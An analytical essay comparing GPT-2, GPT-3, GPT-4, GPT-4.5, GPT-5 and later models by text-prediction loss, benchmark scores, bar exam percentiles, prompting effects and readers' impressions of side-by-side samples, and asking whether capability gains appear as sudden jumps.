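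Experts can go wrong in much the same way when they explain why a model fails. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that its left-to-right design might be the cause and that a model reading in both directions might do better. Wei and colleagues recount that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

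### Three things a "jump" can mean

People who argue about sudden jumps may be talking about the benchmark score, the underlying skill, or whether the jump was predictable, and the evidence differs for each.

Scores on particular tests rise steeply. Nobody disputes that GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers and that the smaller models in its family mostly couldn't. In many cases the steepness comes largely from all-or-nothing scoring and from the gaps in size between the models tested. A steep rise of this kind is a poor guide to how the network changed, but it still matters to someone who needs the whole answer to be correct.

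Sudden changes in skill are harder to establish, because a jump in a score may come from the metric used. On the tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss on correct answers improved before the scores did, which suggests that the ability was already developing. The MMLU and C-Eval results suggest that some skills start late and then grow gradually. The experiments on random seeds and invented biographies are the best evidence for real sudden changes, because the changes appear in the loss itself, but the models and tasks were small or artificial.

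Even a sudden fall in loss can have gradual causes. In Windows on Theory, Barak describes an experiment in which a network learned parity, the task of telling whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Its error and loss both dropped abruptly, but the weights it placed on the relevant bits had been growing more steadily. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose view Berti and colleagues adopt, conclude that no performance curve can show whether a new ability has emerged, and that researchers have to identify the mechanism inside the network behind it. Researchers have begun to do this for only a handful of the 137 abilities that Wei listed. Some skills probably do switch on abruptly in individual training runs, but the evidence doesn't show that most do, or that GPT-3's arithmetic did.

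The case for jumps is strongest when a jump means an ability that people failed to foresee. Forecasters do fairly well at predicting averages over many tasks, and single tasks on which smaller models already have some success. They have much less evidence to use when every model scores at chance, and they can be wrong even about a task whose scores have long followed a steady trend. This was Gwern's main point in 2021, and the later evidence supports it. Barnett expected measured abilities to improve mostly smoothly, and this has also held up fairly well when the metric gives partial credit and the models score above chance. When scores stay flat at chance, the ability may be far out of reach or the next model may have it, and the scores alone don't show which.

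## Measured differences between GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and their successors

OpenAI measured the next-token loss of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both the Penn Treebank and LAMBADA. The Penn Treebank is the old newspaper text used in Barnett's chart. LAMBADA is a set of book passages with the last word removed, chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. OpenAI published the results as perplexities, whose natural logarithms are the losses in nats. The table combines OpenAI's figures for GPT-2 with those from Brown and colleagues for GPT-3. The prompts for both models contained no solved examples.

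| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-3 perplexity | GPT-2 loss (nats) | GPT-3 loss (nats) | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 35.8 | 20.5 | 3.58 | 3.02 | 16% |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 1.10 | 49% |

The Penn Treebank losses are per word. At 1.4 tokens per word, they are about 2.6 nats per token for GPT-2 and 2.2 for GPT-3. The 16% fall means that GPT-3 gave the correct word, on a geometric average, 1.74 times the probability that GPT-2 did. Over a 20-word sentence, this compounds to a factor of about 68,000.

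The Penn Treebank is the better of the two tests because it predates the modern internet, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have trained on it. The LAMBADA result is harder to interpret. A model given only the passage has no indication that the missing word ends the sentence, so it assigns some probability to words that would continue the sentence. When Brown and colleagues put solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format before the passage, GPT-3's perplexity fell from 3.00 to 1.92, or from 1.10 nats to 0.65. Changing the prompt, with the same network, produced a drop more than two fifths as large as the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

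Brown and colleagues estimated that GPT-3's training data also included 57% of the LAMBADA test passages. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites this estimate and suggests that the overlap may partly explain why its own model, T0, predicted only 40.5% of the last words correctly, while the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 predicted 72.5%. However, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's results with and without the overlapping passages and found a negligible difference. Their comparison is more direct evidence, since T0 and GPT-3 differ in many other ways.

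### The halving that was nearer a quarter

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, loss halved on LAMBADA but fell by nearer a quarter on web text, from about 2.30 to 1.73 nats. The halving on web text that Gwern reported in *The Scaling Hypothesis* seems to have come from mixing bits and nats. The formulas that Kaplan and colleagues fitted support this correction. Their formula for model size gives a loss of 2.30 nats for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, and their formula for compute gives 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, close to Gwern's 1.73.

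The loss fell by about 16%, 25% or 49%, depending on the text. It fell most on words whose prediction depends on a long passage, which is consistent with the later gains in prediction coming mainly from harder material.

None of these falls was unusually large compared with the differences within the GPT-2 family, whose smaller versions OpenAI had put through the same tests. From the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, to the full GPT-2, the loss fell by 0.61 nats on the Penn Treebank and 1.40 on LAMBADA. From the full GPT-2 to GPT-3, it fell by 0.56 and 1.06. If people found the second step a much bigger advance than the first, the size of the fall in loss can't be the reason. The same fall may bring different abilities depending on the loss it starts from.

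Published comparisons between these losses and human performance are weak. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) rejects a claim that people have a perplexity of about 12, against GPT-3's 20.5. The human figure came from a different text and a long extrapolation. The paper also suggests that OpenAI's figure for people on LAMBADA, a perplexity of about 1 to 2, was probably an educated guess. It reports an experiment in which people guessed the next token of ordinary internet text, and concludes that models are already better at this. If so, a model can predict text better than people while still being much worse at most things people use text for.

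### Why GPT-4 has no comparable figure

OpenAI published GPT-4's loss only on the company's own code, and it gave no result for GPT-2 or GPT-3 on that code. Outsiders can't easily measure GPT-4's loss on other text, because they would need the probability of every token and OpenAI's public service for GPT-4 doesn't provide that. The result would also be hard to compare with GPT-3's, because the public GPT-4 is a post-trained model whose probabilities no longer describe ordinary text. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows that the model's confidence in its answers to exam questions matched its accuracy much better before post-training than after.

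Scaling laws give a rough idea of how far the loss may have fallen. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI historically increased training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. For a hundred times GPT-3's compute, the formula behind Gwern's 1.73, which has no floor, predicts a fall of 0.34 nats, to 1.39. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a fall of 0.11 nats, from 2.01 to 1.90, if the developer also moves to 20 training tokens per parameter.

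The two predictions differ by a factor of three, and neither is based on GPT-4's actual text or design. Both are well below the drop of about 0.57 nats from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If they are roughly right, GPT-4's gains came with a smaller fall in loss than GPT-3's did.

### Scores beside the losses

The next table lists the known losses alongside scores on several tests. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The two older models' MMLU scores and GPT-3's HumanEval score come from the papers that introduced those tests, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) for MMLU and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (OpenAI, 2021) for HumanEval.

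| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank loss (nats per word) | 3.58 | 3.02 | – | – |
| LAMBADA loss, no examples (nats) | 2.16 | 1.10 | – | – |
| LAMBADA accuracy, no examples | 63% | 76% | – | – |
| CoQA, questions about a passage, no examples (out of 100) | 55 | 82 | – | – |
| Natural Questions, factual questions, with examples | 4% | 30% | – | – |
| HellaSwag, everyday scenes, with examples | – | 79% | 86% | 95% |
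| MMLU, exam questions | 32% (fine-tuned) | 44% | 70% | 86% |
| HumanEval, short programs | – | 0% | 48% | 67% |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | – | – | 213 | 298 |

GPT-3 scored higher than GPT-2 on every test they share, but by very different amounts. On LAMBADA the loss halved and accuracy rose by 13 points. On Natural Questions, where the model has to recall a fact without looking it up, the score rose sevenfold. No one could have predicted these differences from a single figure for the fall in loss.

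The gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 look even larger, but the comparison is between a base model from 2020 and a post-trained product from 2023. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 19 points above guessing and GPT-4 scored 61 points above. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems and GPT-4 solved two thirds.

### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's most widely quoted result was its score of 298 on a simulated bar exam, the test that people in most American states must pass to practise law. OpenAI said this score was around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5's was around the bottom 10%.

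Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the percentile depended heavily on whom GPT-4 was up against. The figure near the 90th percentile came from February sittings of the exam. Many people who sit it in February have already failed it in July, so the group scores well below average. Against people who sat the exam in July, Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. His estimates for other groups were lower:

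| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| First-time test takers | 62nd percentile | 42nd percentile |
| People who passed | 48th percentile | 15th percentile |

The re-analysis doesn't change the 85-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same exam, but it does change how GPT-4 compares with human test-takers. By these estimates, GPT-4 did about as well as a typical person who passes, though its essays were weaker than those of most people who pass. Exam percentiles have this problem in general, because they depend on the comparison group as well as on the model's score.

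The results were uneven even within one report. GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the 5th percentile of users, as GPT-3.5's had been.

### What changed besides the loss

OpenAI changed the training text between generations as well as the amount of computing power. It trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, excluding Wikipedia. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of crawled web text down to 570 gigabytes and added books, Wikipedia and more recommended pages. They sampled more often from the sources they considered better, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered crawl. This weighting probably improved answers to factual questions more than it improved average loss.

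The coding scores show most clearly how much the choice of training text matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included code from GitHub, solved 11%. Codex, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on GitHub code, solved 29%. Both models were less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. Their loss on code was presumably much lower than GPT-3's, but their loss on ordinary prose would not have revealed this. At least part of the rise from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4's 67% must also come from a change in training text.

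Prompting can matter as much as the difference between two models. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no solved examples, with one, and with several:

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34% | 66% | 80% |
| WebQuestions, factual questions | 14% | 25% | 42% |
| Natural Questions | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| LAMBADA | 76% | 73% | 86% |

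The loss on ordinary text is the same across each row because the model is the same. GPT-3's well-known 80% on addition therefore depends on the prompt full of sums as well as the model. The best prompts for GPT-2 may also never have been found, which would make the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 look larger than it was. Gwern, however, thinks that learning from examples in the prompt is exactly what GPT-3 could do and GPT-2 couldn't.

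A model's context is the amount of text it can take in at once, and a longer context has room for more examples. The limit was 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, 2,048 for GPT-3 and 8,192 for the standard version of GPT-4. Brown and colleagues could usually fit 10 to 100 examples into GPT-3's context. A longer context can also lower the loss, because the model can use more of a document's earlier text to predict what comes next.

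Overlap between training and test data could have inflated GPT-3's scores on benchmarks other than LAMBADA too. OpenAI had tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues flagged every test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. They flagged more than half of the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks. When they rescored GPT-3 on only the unflagged questions, most results barely changed.

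On three reading tests, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flagged more than 90% of the questions as possibly contaminated, but in the cases it checked, the training data contained the passage and not the question and answer. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, removing the flagged questions lowered GPT-3's score by 3 points. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier. Contamination therefore explains little of GPT-3's improvement, although it is harder to rule out for later models whose training data is secret.

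Post-training is the difference people mention most often, and its effect depends on the task. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams before and after training with human feedback. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The knowledge and reasoning behind those answers must therefore have come from pretraining. This result is some of the best evidence that post-training didn't cause the improvement in exam scores between generations.

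Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar division across about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. Base models came close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but were far below it on competition mathematics and on a test of following instructions exactly.

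Zhang and colleagues also fitted these ceilings to older models and checked them against newer ones. The ceilings held on four tests, including MMLU-Pro, but on competition mathematics newer models repeatedly exceeded them at the same pretraining compute. Developers have therefore been getting better mathematical performance from the same amount of pretraining, but not much more knowledge. The study is observational, since the models come from many developers with their own data and methods, and Zhang and colleagues say that compute isn't the only driver.

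Tools matter more for recent models. OpenAI tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 by giving the model a piece of text to continue and scoring what it wrote. A current model may run code, search the web and correct itself before it answers. When a test allows this, the score depends on the whole system, and the base model's loss is only one factor.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of more pretraining

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the nearest thing to an experiment on pretraining alone. It answered directly, without the long written reasoning of the "thinking" models OpenAI was selling at the same time. OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.5, but the usual estimate is about ten times as much as for GPT-4. That fits a half-generation step, if a whole generation meant a hundredfold increase.

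OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, the company's standard chat model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
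| MMMLU, exam questions in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| MMMU, questions with images | 69.1% | 74.4% | – |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance coding jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all seven tests. It made 38% fewer errors on the science questions and solved about 11 of the 30 competition problems, while GPT-4o solved about 3. On SimpleQA, 37.1% of its answers were wrong, compared with 61.8% of GPT-4o's. These are substantial gains for a model that doesn't reason at length. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query.

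For comparison, the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that a tenfold increase in compute at about this scale lowers the loss by less than 0.03 nats. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows either model's loss. But if it is roughly right, average loss fell very little while the score on graduate-level science rose 18 points.

o3-mini, a small model, recalled far fewer facts but solved more than twice as many of the competition problems. Pretraining seems to be the better way to add knowledge, while training a model to reason is a much cheaper way to improve its mathematics. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found across thousands of open models.

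The GPT-4.5 results don't isolate the effect of scaling up pretraining. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o, which is later than the original GPT-4 and has its own undisclosed training. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the gains to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", its term for pretraining, but also calls the model a step forward in scaling both pretraining and post-training, and describes new techniques for training it on data derived from smaller models. Some of the improvement must come from the post-training and the new techniques, and the published scores don't show how much.

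OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." This is a developer's claim about its own product, and the scores support only a weaker version of it, because GPT-4o already had some success on every test in the table. Competition mathematics comes closest to a new ability, but a much smaller model did far better on it by other means.

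### GPT-5: less training compute and higher scores

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks very likely took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, about twice GPT-4.5's score. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training and that many of the hardest problems had faulty tests, so it is now a poor guide to differences between high scores. These flaws are unlikely to explain all of the 37-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5.

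Epoch's explanation is that money spent on post-training had begun to improve models more than money spent on pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch estimates that, with the methods then introduced for reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute and cost far less. A developer could reach the same overall performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

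In Epoch's round-number example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get similar results with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

Epoch suggests that OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it had little time and was under pressure from competitors, especially in coding. Applying them would have taken many carefully made training tasks and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Epoch is inferring this from outside the company, but the explanation is plausible.

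If Epoch is right, GPT-5's base model may well have had a higher loss than GPT-4.5's, which would mean the better product was worse at predicting text. But OpenAI could have found ways to reach the same loss with less compute. It is also hard to say exactly how much compute went into GPT-5. Epoch notes that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and that it is unclear whether the large model's compute should then count toward the smaller model's total. GPT-5 could have benefited from GPT-4.5's pretraining in this way.

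Epoch's figures cover only the final training run. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also did not conclude that pretraining was no longer worthwhile. Post-training took little extra compute to expand because it started so small. By one estimate Epoch cites, it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon become a large part of the budget, and Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

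### Comparing the steps between generations

GPT-5 disappointed some people who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so Epoch AI compared that step with the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements in both. Its method made large gains likely, as Epoch more or less acknowledges, because for each step it chose tests that people cited widely at the time and that the earlier model struggled with. It also measured gains in raw percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%.

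By the time GPT-5 came out, models had reached nearly full marks on most of the tests on which GPT-3 had earned a meaningful score. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and its o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval. Epoch had no results from the original GPT-4 on three of the newer tests, so it used versions of GPT-4 released up to a year later. If anything, this makes the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

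One measure covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Epoch reports that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The horizon doubled 5.2 times in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.6 times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about every six and a half months before GPT-4 and slightly faster after it.

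Training compute grew much faster from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first increase was around a hundredfold. The second was less than tenfold, if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4. Epoch says that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The length of task that models could handle kept growing at the same pace while pretraining compute barely grew, so lower loss can't have been the main cause of the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It remains a good candidate for the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4, alongside better data and post-training.

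The exact multiples depend on METR's set of tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR used a revised set and put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214, a 61-fold increase rather than a 25-fold one. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and a full 20% cut to GPT-5's value would still leave an increase of about 49-fold. Early models are hard to place on this scale because they succeed only at tasks that take people seconds or minutes. The latest models are hard to place because METR has too few long tasks, and it considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

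The Epoch Capabilities Index is less tied to any one set of tasks. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so that one can compare models that never took the same tests. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its later page on GPT-6 Astra (2026), the scores were:

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) | December 2024 | 142.3 |
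| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the index rose by about 10 points a year, and from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra by about 16. Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and put the recent trend at 14 or 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score is roughly what that trend would predict. The index includes the many models released between these versions, and it shows a steady climb rather than the four or five large steps that the version numbers suggest. The climb got steeper around the time developers began to invest heavily in reasoning.

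## Side-by-side samples and the impressions of long-term users

Most people have judged the GPT models by their writing rather than their scores. In August 2025 OpenAI published a web page that lets readers compare how five models answered the same 14 prompts: GPT-1 from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019, a 2021 version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-001, the GPT-4 of March 2023, and GPT-5. One prompt asks for a 50-word story about a toaster that becomes sentient.

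- GPT-1 produced a scrap of dialogue about an idea that can be killed and yet could never die. It didn't mention a toaster.
- GPT-2 produced more writing assignments, including a 100-word story about the members of something called BBWA and a piece on sustainability.
- text-davinci-001 wrote about a toaster that grows to love a voice, overhears that a newer model will replace it, and starts burning the bread. The text breaks off mid-sentence after 84 words.
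- GPT-4 wrote about a toaster that wakes at 7:15, learns to communicate through pictures on toast and becomes a cherished confidant. The story is exactly 50 words long.
- GPT-5 wrote about a toaster that refuses to burn another slice and dreams of freedom beyond kitchens, in 49 words, or 50 if "mid-air" counts as two.

The biggest change, between GPT-2 and text-davinci-001, is also the hardest to interpret. GPT-1 and GPT-2 are base models, while OpenAI had trained the other three to carry out requests. On the web, a request for a 50-word story may well appear in a list of assignments, so GPT-2's answer is a reasonable continuation. GPT-1 was trained on books and tended to continue any prompt as fiction. We can't judge from either answer how well the model could have written about a toaster.

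OpenAI's samples improve more gradually when the request is for a limerick about a dog. GPT-1 again wrote a piece of a novel. GPT-2 wrote five lines of verse that mention a dog but don't rhyme like a limerick. text-davinci-001's poem more or less had the right rhymes, but its rhythm was clumsy. The last two models wrote proper limericks.

Post-training also affects how a model talks. When OpenAI asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 what they would say to a future OpenAI model, GPT-4 disclaimed personal desires and then listed five topics for discussion. GPT-5 wrote in a chatty, curious tone and ended with a question to the reader. The difference is obvious, but it probably reflects how OpenAI wanted each product to behave rather than how well each predicts text. Newer models can also reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* gives benchmark results at high reasoning effort, a setting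 with no equivalent in GPT-2.

Readers of the forum Hacker News, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces, disagreed about which toaster story was best. One found text-davinci-001's much better than the two later ones, while another thought GPT-5's was significantly better. A third got a stranger, livelier story from GPT-5 by adding "make it evocative and weird" to the request. Several complained that OpenAI had left out models, including the first ChatGPT and every model between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Another wanted a range of answers from each model at different settings instead of a single excerpt.

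### When the same prompt suits one model better

The magazine Asterisk made a similar comparison in 2023. It gave the most advanced models of the previous few years the same prompt and compared the outputs using what it called "completely subjective personal judgements from untrained people on the internet". One good reason to compare models this way is that someone who doesn't know what a score of 86.4 on MMLU means can still see that one paragraph makes more sense than another. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, likewise urged people to read GPT-3's samples for themselves.

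But using the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had two GPT-3 models, Babbage and the larger Curie, translate French into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the GPT-3 paper, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 | 2.8 |
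| Format of the GPT-3 paper, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 | 2.8 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 | 9.8 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 | 9.6 |
| A sentence introducing a masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 | 6.4 |

Curie leads Babbage by about 3 points or about 10, depending on the prompt. Babbage with the "masterful translator" prompt beats Curie with the GPT-3 paper's first format by nearly 8 points. People who each tried a single prompt could therefore reach very different conclusions about how much the larger model had improved.

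The scores also suggest that solved examples mainly show the model which task is wanted. Reynolds and McDonell argue this, since ten sentences are too few to teach it French. With the plain labels, a single example made both models worse, apparently because they continued it as part of a story. nost describes a follow-up by the pseudonymous writer janus, who found that when a prompt without examples failed, the model had often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. An average score doesn't distinguish these failures from mediocre translations. The experiment covers only one task, but it shows that a model can give a bad answer even when it is capable of a good one.

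### Who was the second president?

A well-known example of apparent stages in learning involves the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan, Katz and colleagues (2020) asked models of the GPT-3 family to name the first and second US presidents. The smallest gave the right names hardly any probability. Larger ones gave most of their probability to George Washington for both questions, and only still larger models got both right. The paper called these "phases of learning", although the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size. According to a chart caption that nost quotes, models with 100 million parameters answer Washington for every president, while models with 3 billion get the order right.

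As with multiple-choice scoring, a smooth change in probability can look like a distinct stage, because the model's most probable answer changes only once, when John Adams becomes more probable than Washington.

nost thought the caption was unfair to small models, having seen some with under a billion parameters discuss more obscure subjects with accuracy far above chance. So nost tried a different prompt: a list of all the presidents up to Donald Trump, with their dates in office. nost fed the whole list through each model once and recorded its prediction for the first token of each new name. The test covered the four sizes of GPT-2 and four models from OpenAI's paid service.

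nost also looked at the rank of the right answer among all the tokens the model considered. The smaller GPT-2 models gave low probabilities to every candidate, so their top guesses were often wrong, but the right answer was frequently among their first ten. On this measure they knew something about the order of the presidents, and OpenAI's questions hadn't revealed it. nost never finished writing up the test, but planned to argue that people see stages in coarse evidence where finer evidence would show continuous improvement.

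The test is a good objection to the caption, though it doesn't prove that the small models knew the order well. Several presidents were called John, James or William, so a model can often rank the correct first token in its top ten by guessing common first names. The list also includes all the earlier presidents, which makes the task closer to reciting than to answering a question. Many people can recite the alphabet but have to think about which letter comes before Q. nost warned that the results probably wouldn't carry over to other prompts.

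Hu and Frank (2024) offer more systematic evidence in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They gave 13 open base models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, each task in two forms. For word prediction, they either measured the probability of the last word of a LAMBADA passage directly or put a question before the passage asking which word was most likely to come next. For grammar, they either compared the probabilities of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" or asked the model which sentence was more correct.

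Models generally scored worse when they had to interpret a question, and the drop in scores was largest for small models. This difference between small and large models was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and one of two reasoning tasks. Similarly, a single model showed its abilities earlier in training when tested with the less demanding methods. Testing models by asking questions therefore tends to exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one. It doesn't exaggerate the difference in usefulness in the same way, because a model that can't follow a question is little help to the person asking it. Better text prediction can also make a model better at working out what a prompt calls for.

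nost's remedy was to train a model on a task to find out whether it could do it. With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Either GPT-3 could do much more than prompting revealed, or the extra size had achieved remarkably little. nost first wrote that no one knew which, but withdrew that claim in November 2021. By then, P-tuning, which trains the prompt itself instead of having a person write it, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. But nost knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3.

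### How many samples it takes to find a good one

In a passage that nost quotes, Gwern wrote that it was hard to say what a drop of 0.1 bits per character meant for fiction. Instead, he tried to quantify his impressions by estimating how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing to other people.

| Model | Parameters | Poems read for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 117 million | A few hundred |
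| Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 50–100 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3–5 |

He described the last step as roughly a twentyfold improvement. He felt it was definitely larger than the step from the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 to the full version, but the increase in size was also much larger. If we take 300, 75 and 4 as round values for the three rows, the share of poems worth keeping rose about 3.5-fold for each tenfold increase in parameters up to the full GPT-2, and about fourfold from there to GPT-3. The ranges are too wide to show that the two rates were the same, but they don't suggest a break in the trend at GPT-3.

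These are one reader's recollections, and his standard may have changed as he read better poems. Gwern had also fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry, which should have helped it, while GPT-3 had no such training and reached its ratio only after he found a good prompt. Still, the ratios show a difference that a page of chosen samples would hide. To collect 20 good poems, Gwern would have had to read about 1,500 from GPT-2 but only 80 from GPT-3.

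Selection can therefore make two models look much closer than they are. At these rates, the best of 100 poems would meet Gwern's standard about three times in four for GPT-2 and almost always for GPT-3. Picking a weak answer from the old model and a strong one from the new would make the difference look too large. OpenAI doesn't explain on its progress page how it chose the answers, so readers can't tell whether selection made the difference look smaller or larger.

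nost had a different objection: the ratio counts failures without showing what kind they are. A student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test may know half the methods, or may have got tired. A language model can fail in stranger ways. It may solve a problem that says "find X" and fail the same problem when it says "solve for X". Or it may make one stray mistake and then repeat it, because the most likely continuation of a weak student's test paper is more weak answers. All of these could produce a score of 50%, but only the first kind of student clearly lacks half the knowledge.

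nost gave an example of a GPT-3 failure that no ordinary writer would produce. The sample begins as a nearly exact copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. The plot summary then wanders into fan fiction, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in hospital, and the text ends as a bland film review. According to nost, larger models go longer before such a collapse, but the collapse is as bad when it comes.

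nost drew a comparison with a Fourier series, which approximates a shape by adding up waves. If the shape has a sudden step, the sum overshoots next to it. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot, so the approximation becomes excellent at any fixed distance from the step, but the height of the overshoot, which is the worst error, never falls to zero. Gwern's ratio measures something like the width of the bad region. That may be all that matters to a poet who can throw away bad drafts, but someone who relies on the model without checking its output also needs to know how bad the worst output is.

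### One bot, four sizes of model

Few people have followed these models as closely as nost, who ran a bot that wrote posts on Tumblr. The bot started on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, then moved to the full GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, and later to EleutherAI models with 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion. By the time of the essay, the bot had written 80,138 posts and nost had read tens of thousands of model samples.

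nost found each upgrade almost imperceptible, and was willing to put what little difference there was down to confirmation bias. All three together were noticeable, and the bot did feel a little smarter at the end. But nost couldn't name anything specific it had learned. The bot had begun to write occasionally in other languages at 2.7 billion parameters, probably because EleutherAI used different training text. Otherwise it just went on longer before it stopped making sense.

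Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size implies that the three upgrades would have lowered the loss by roughly 0.12, 0.10 and 0.13 nats per token, or 0.35 in total. These figures are only illustrative, because the training text was different and nost fine-tuned the models for the bot. But they suggest that a very experienced reader could barely notice a drop of a tenth of a nat, and could notice a drop of a third of a nat without being much impressed. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger, at about 0.57 nats on web text, and most people saw it all at once.

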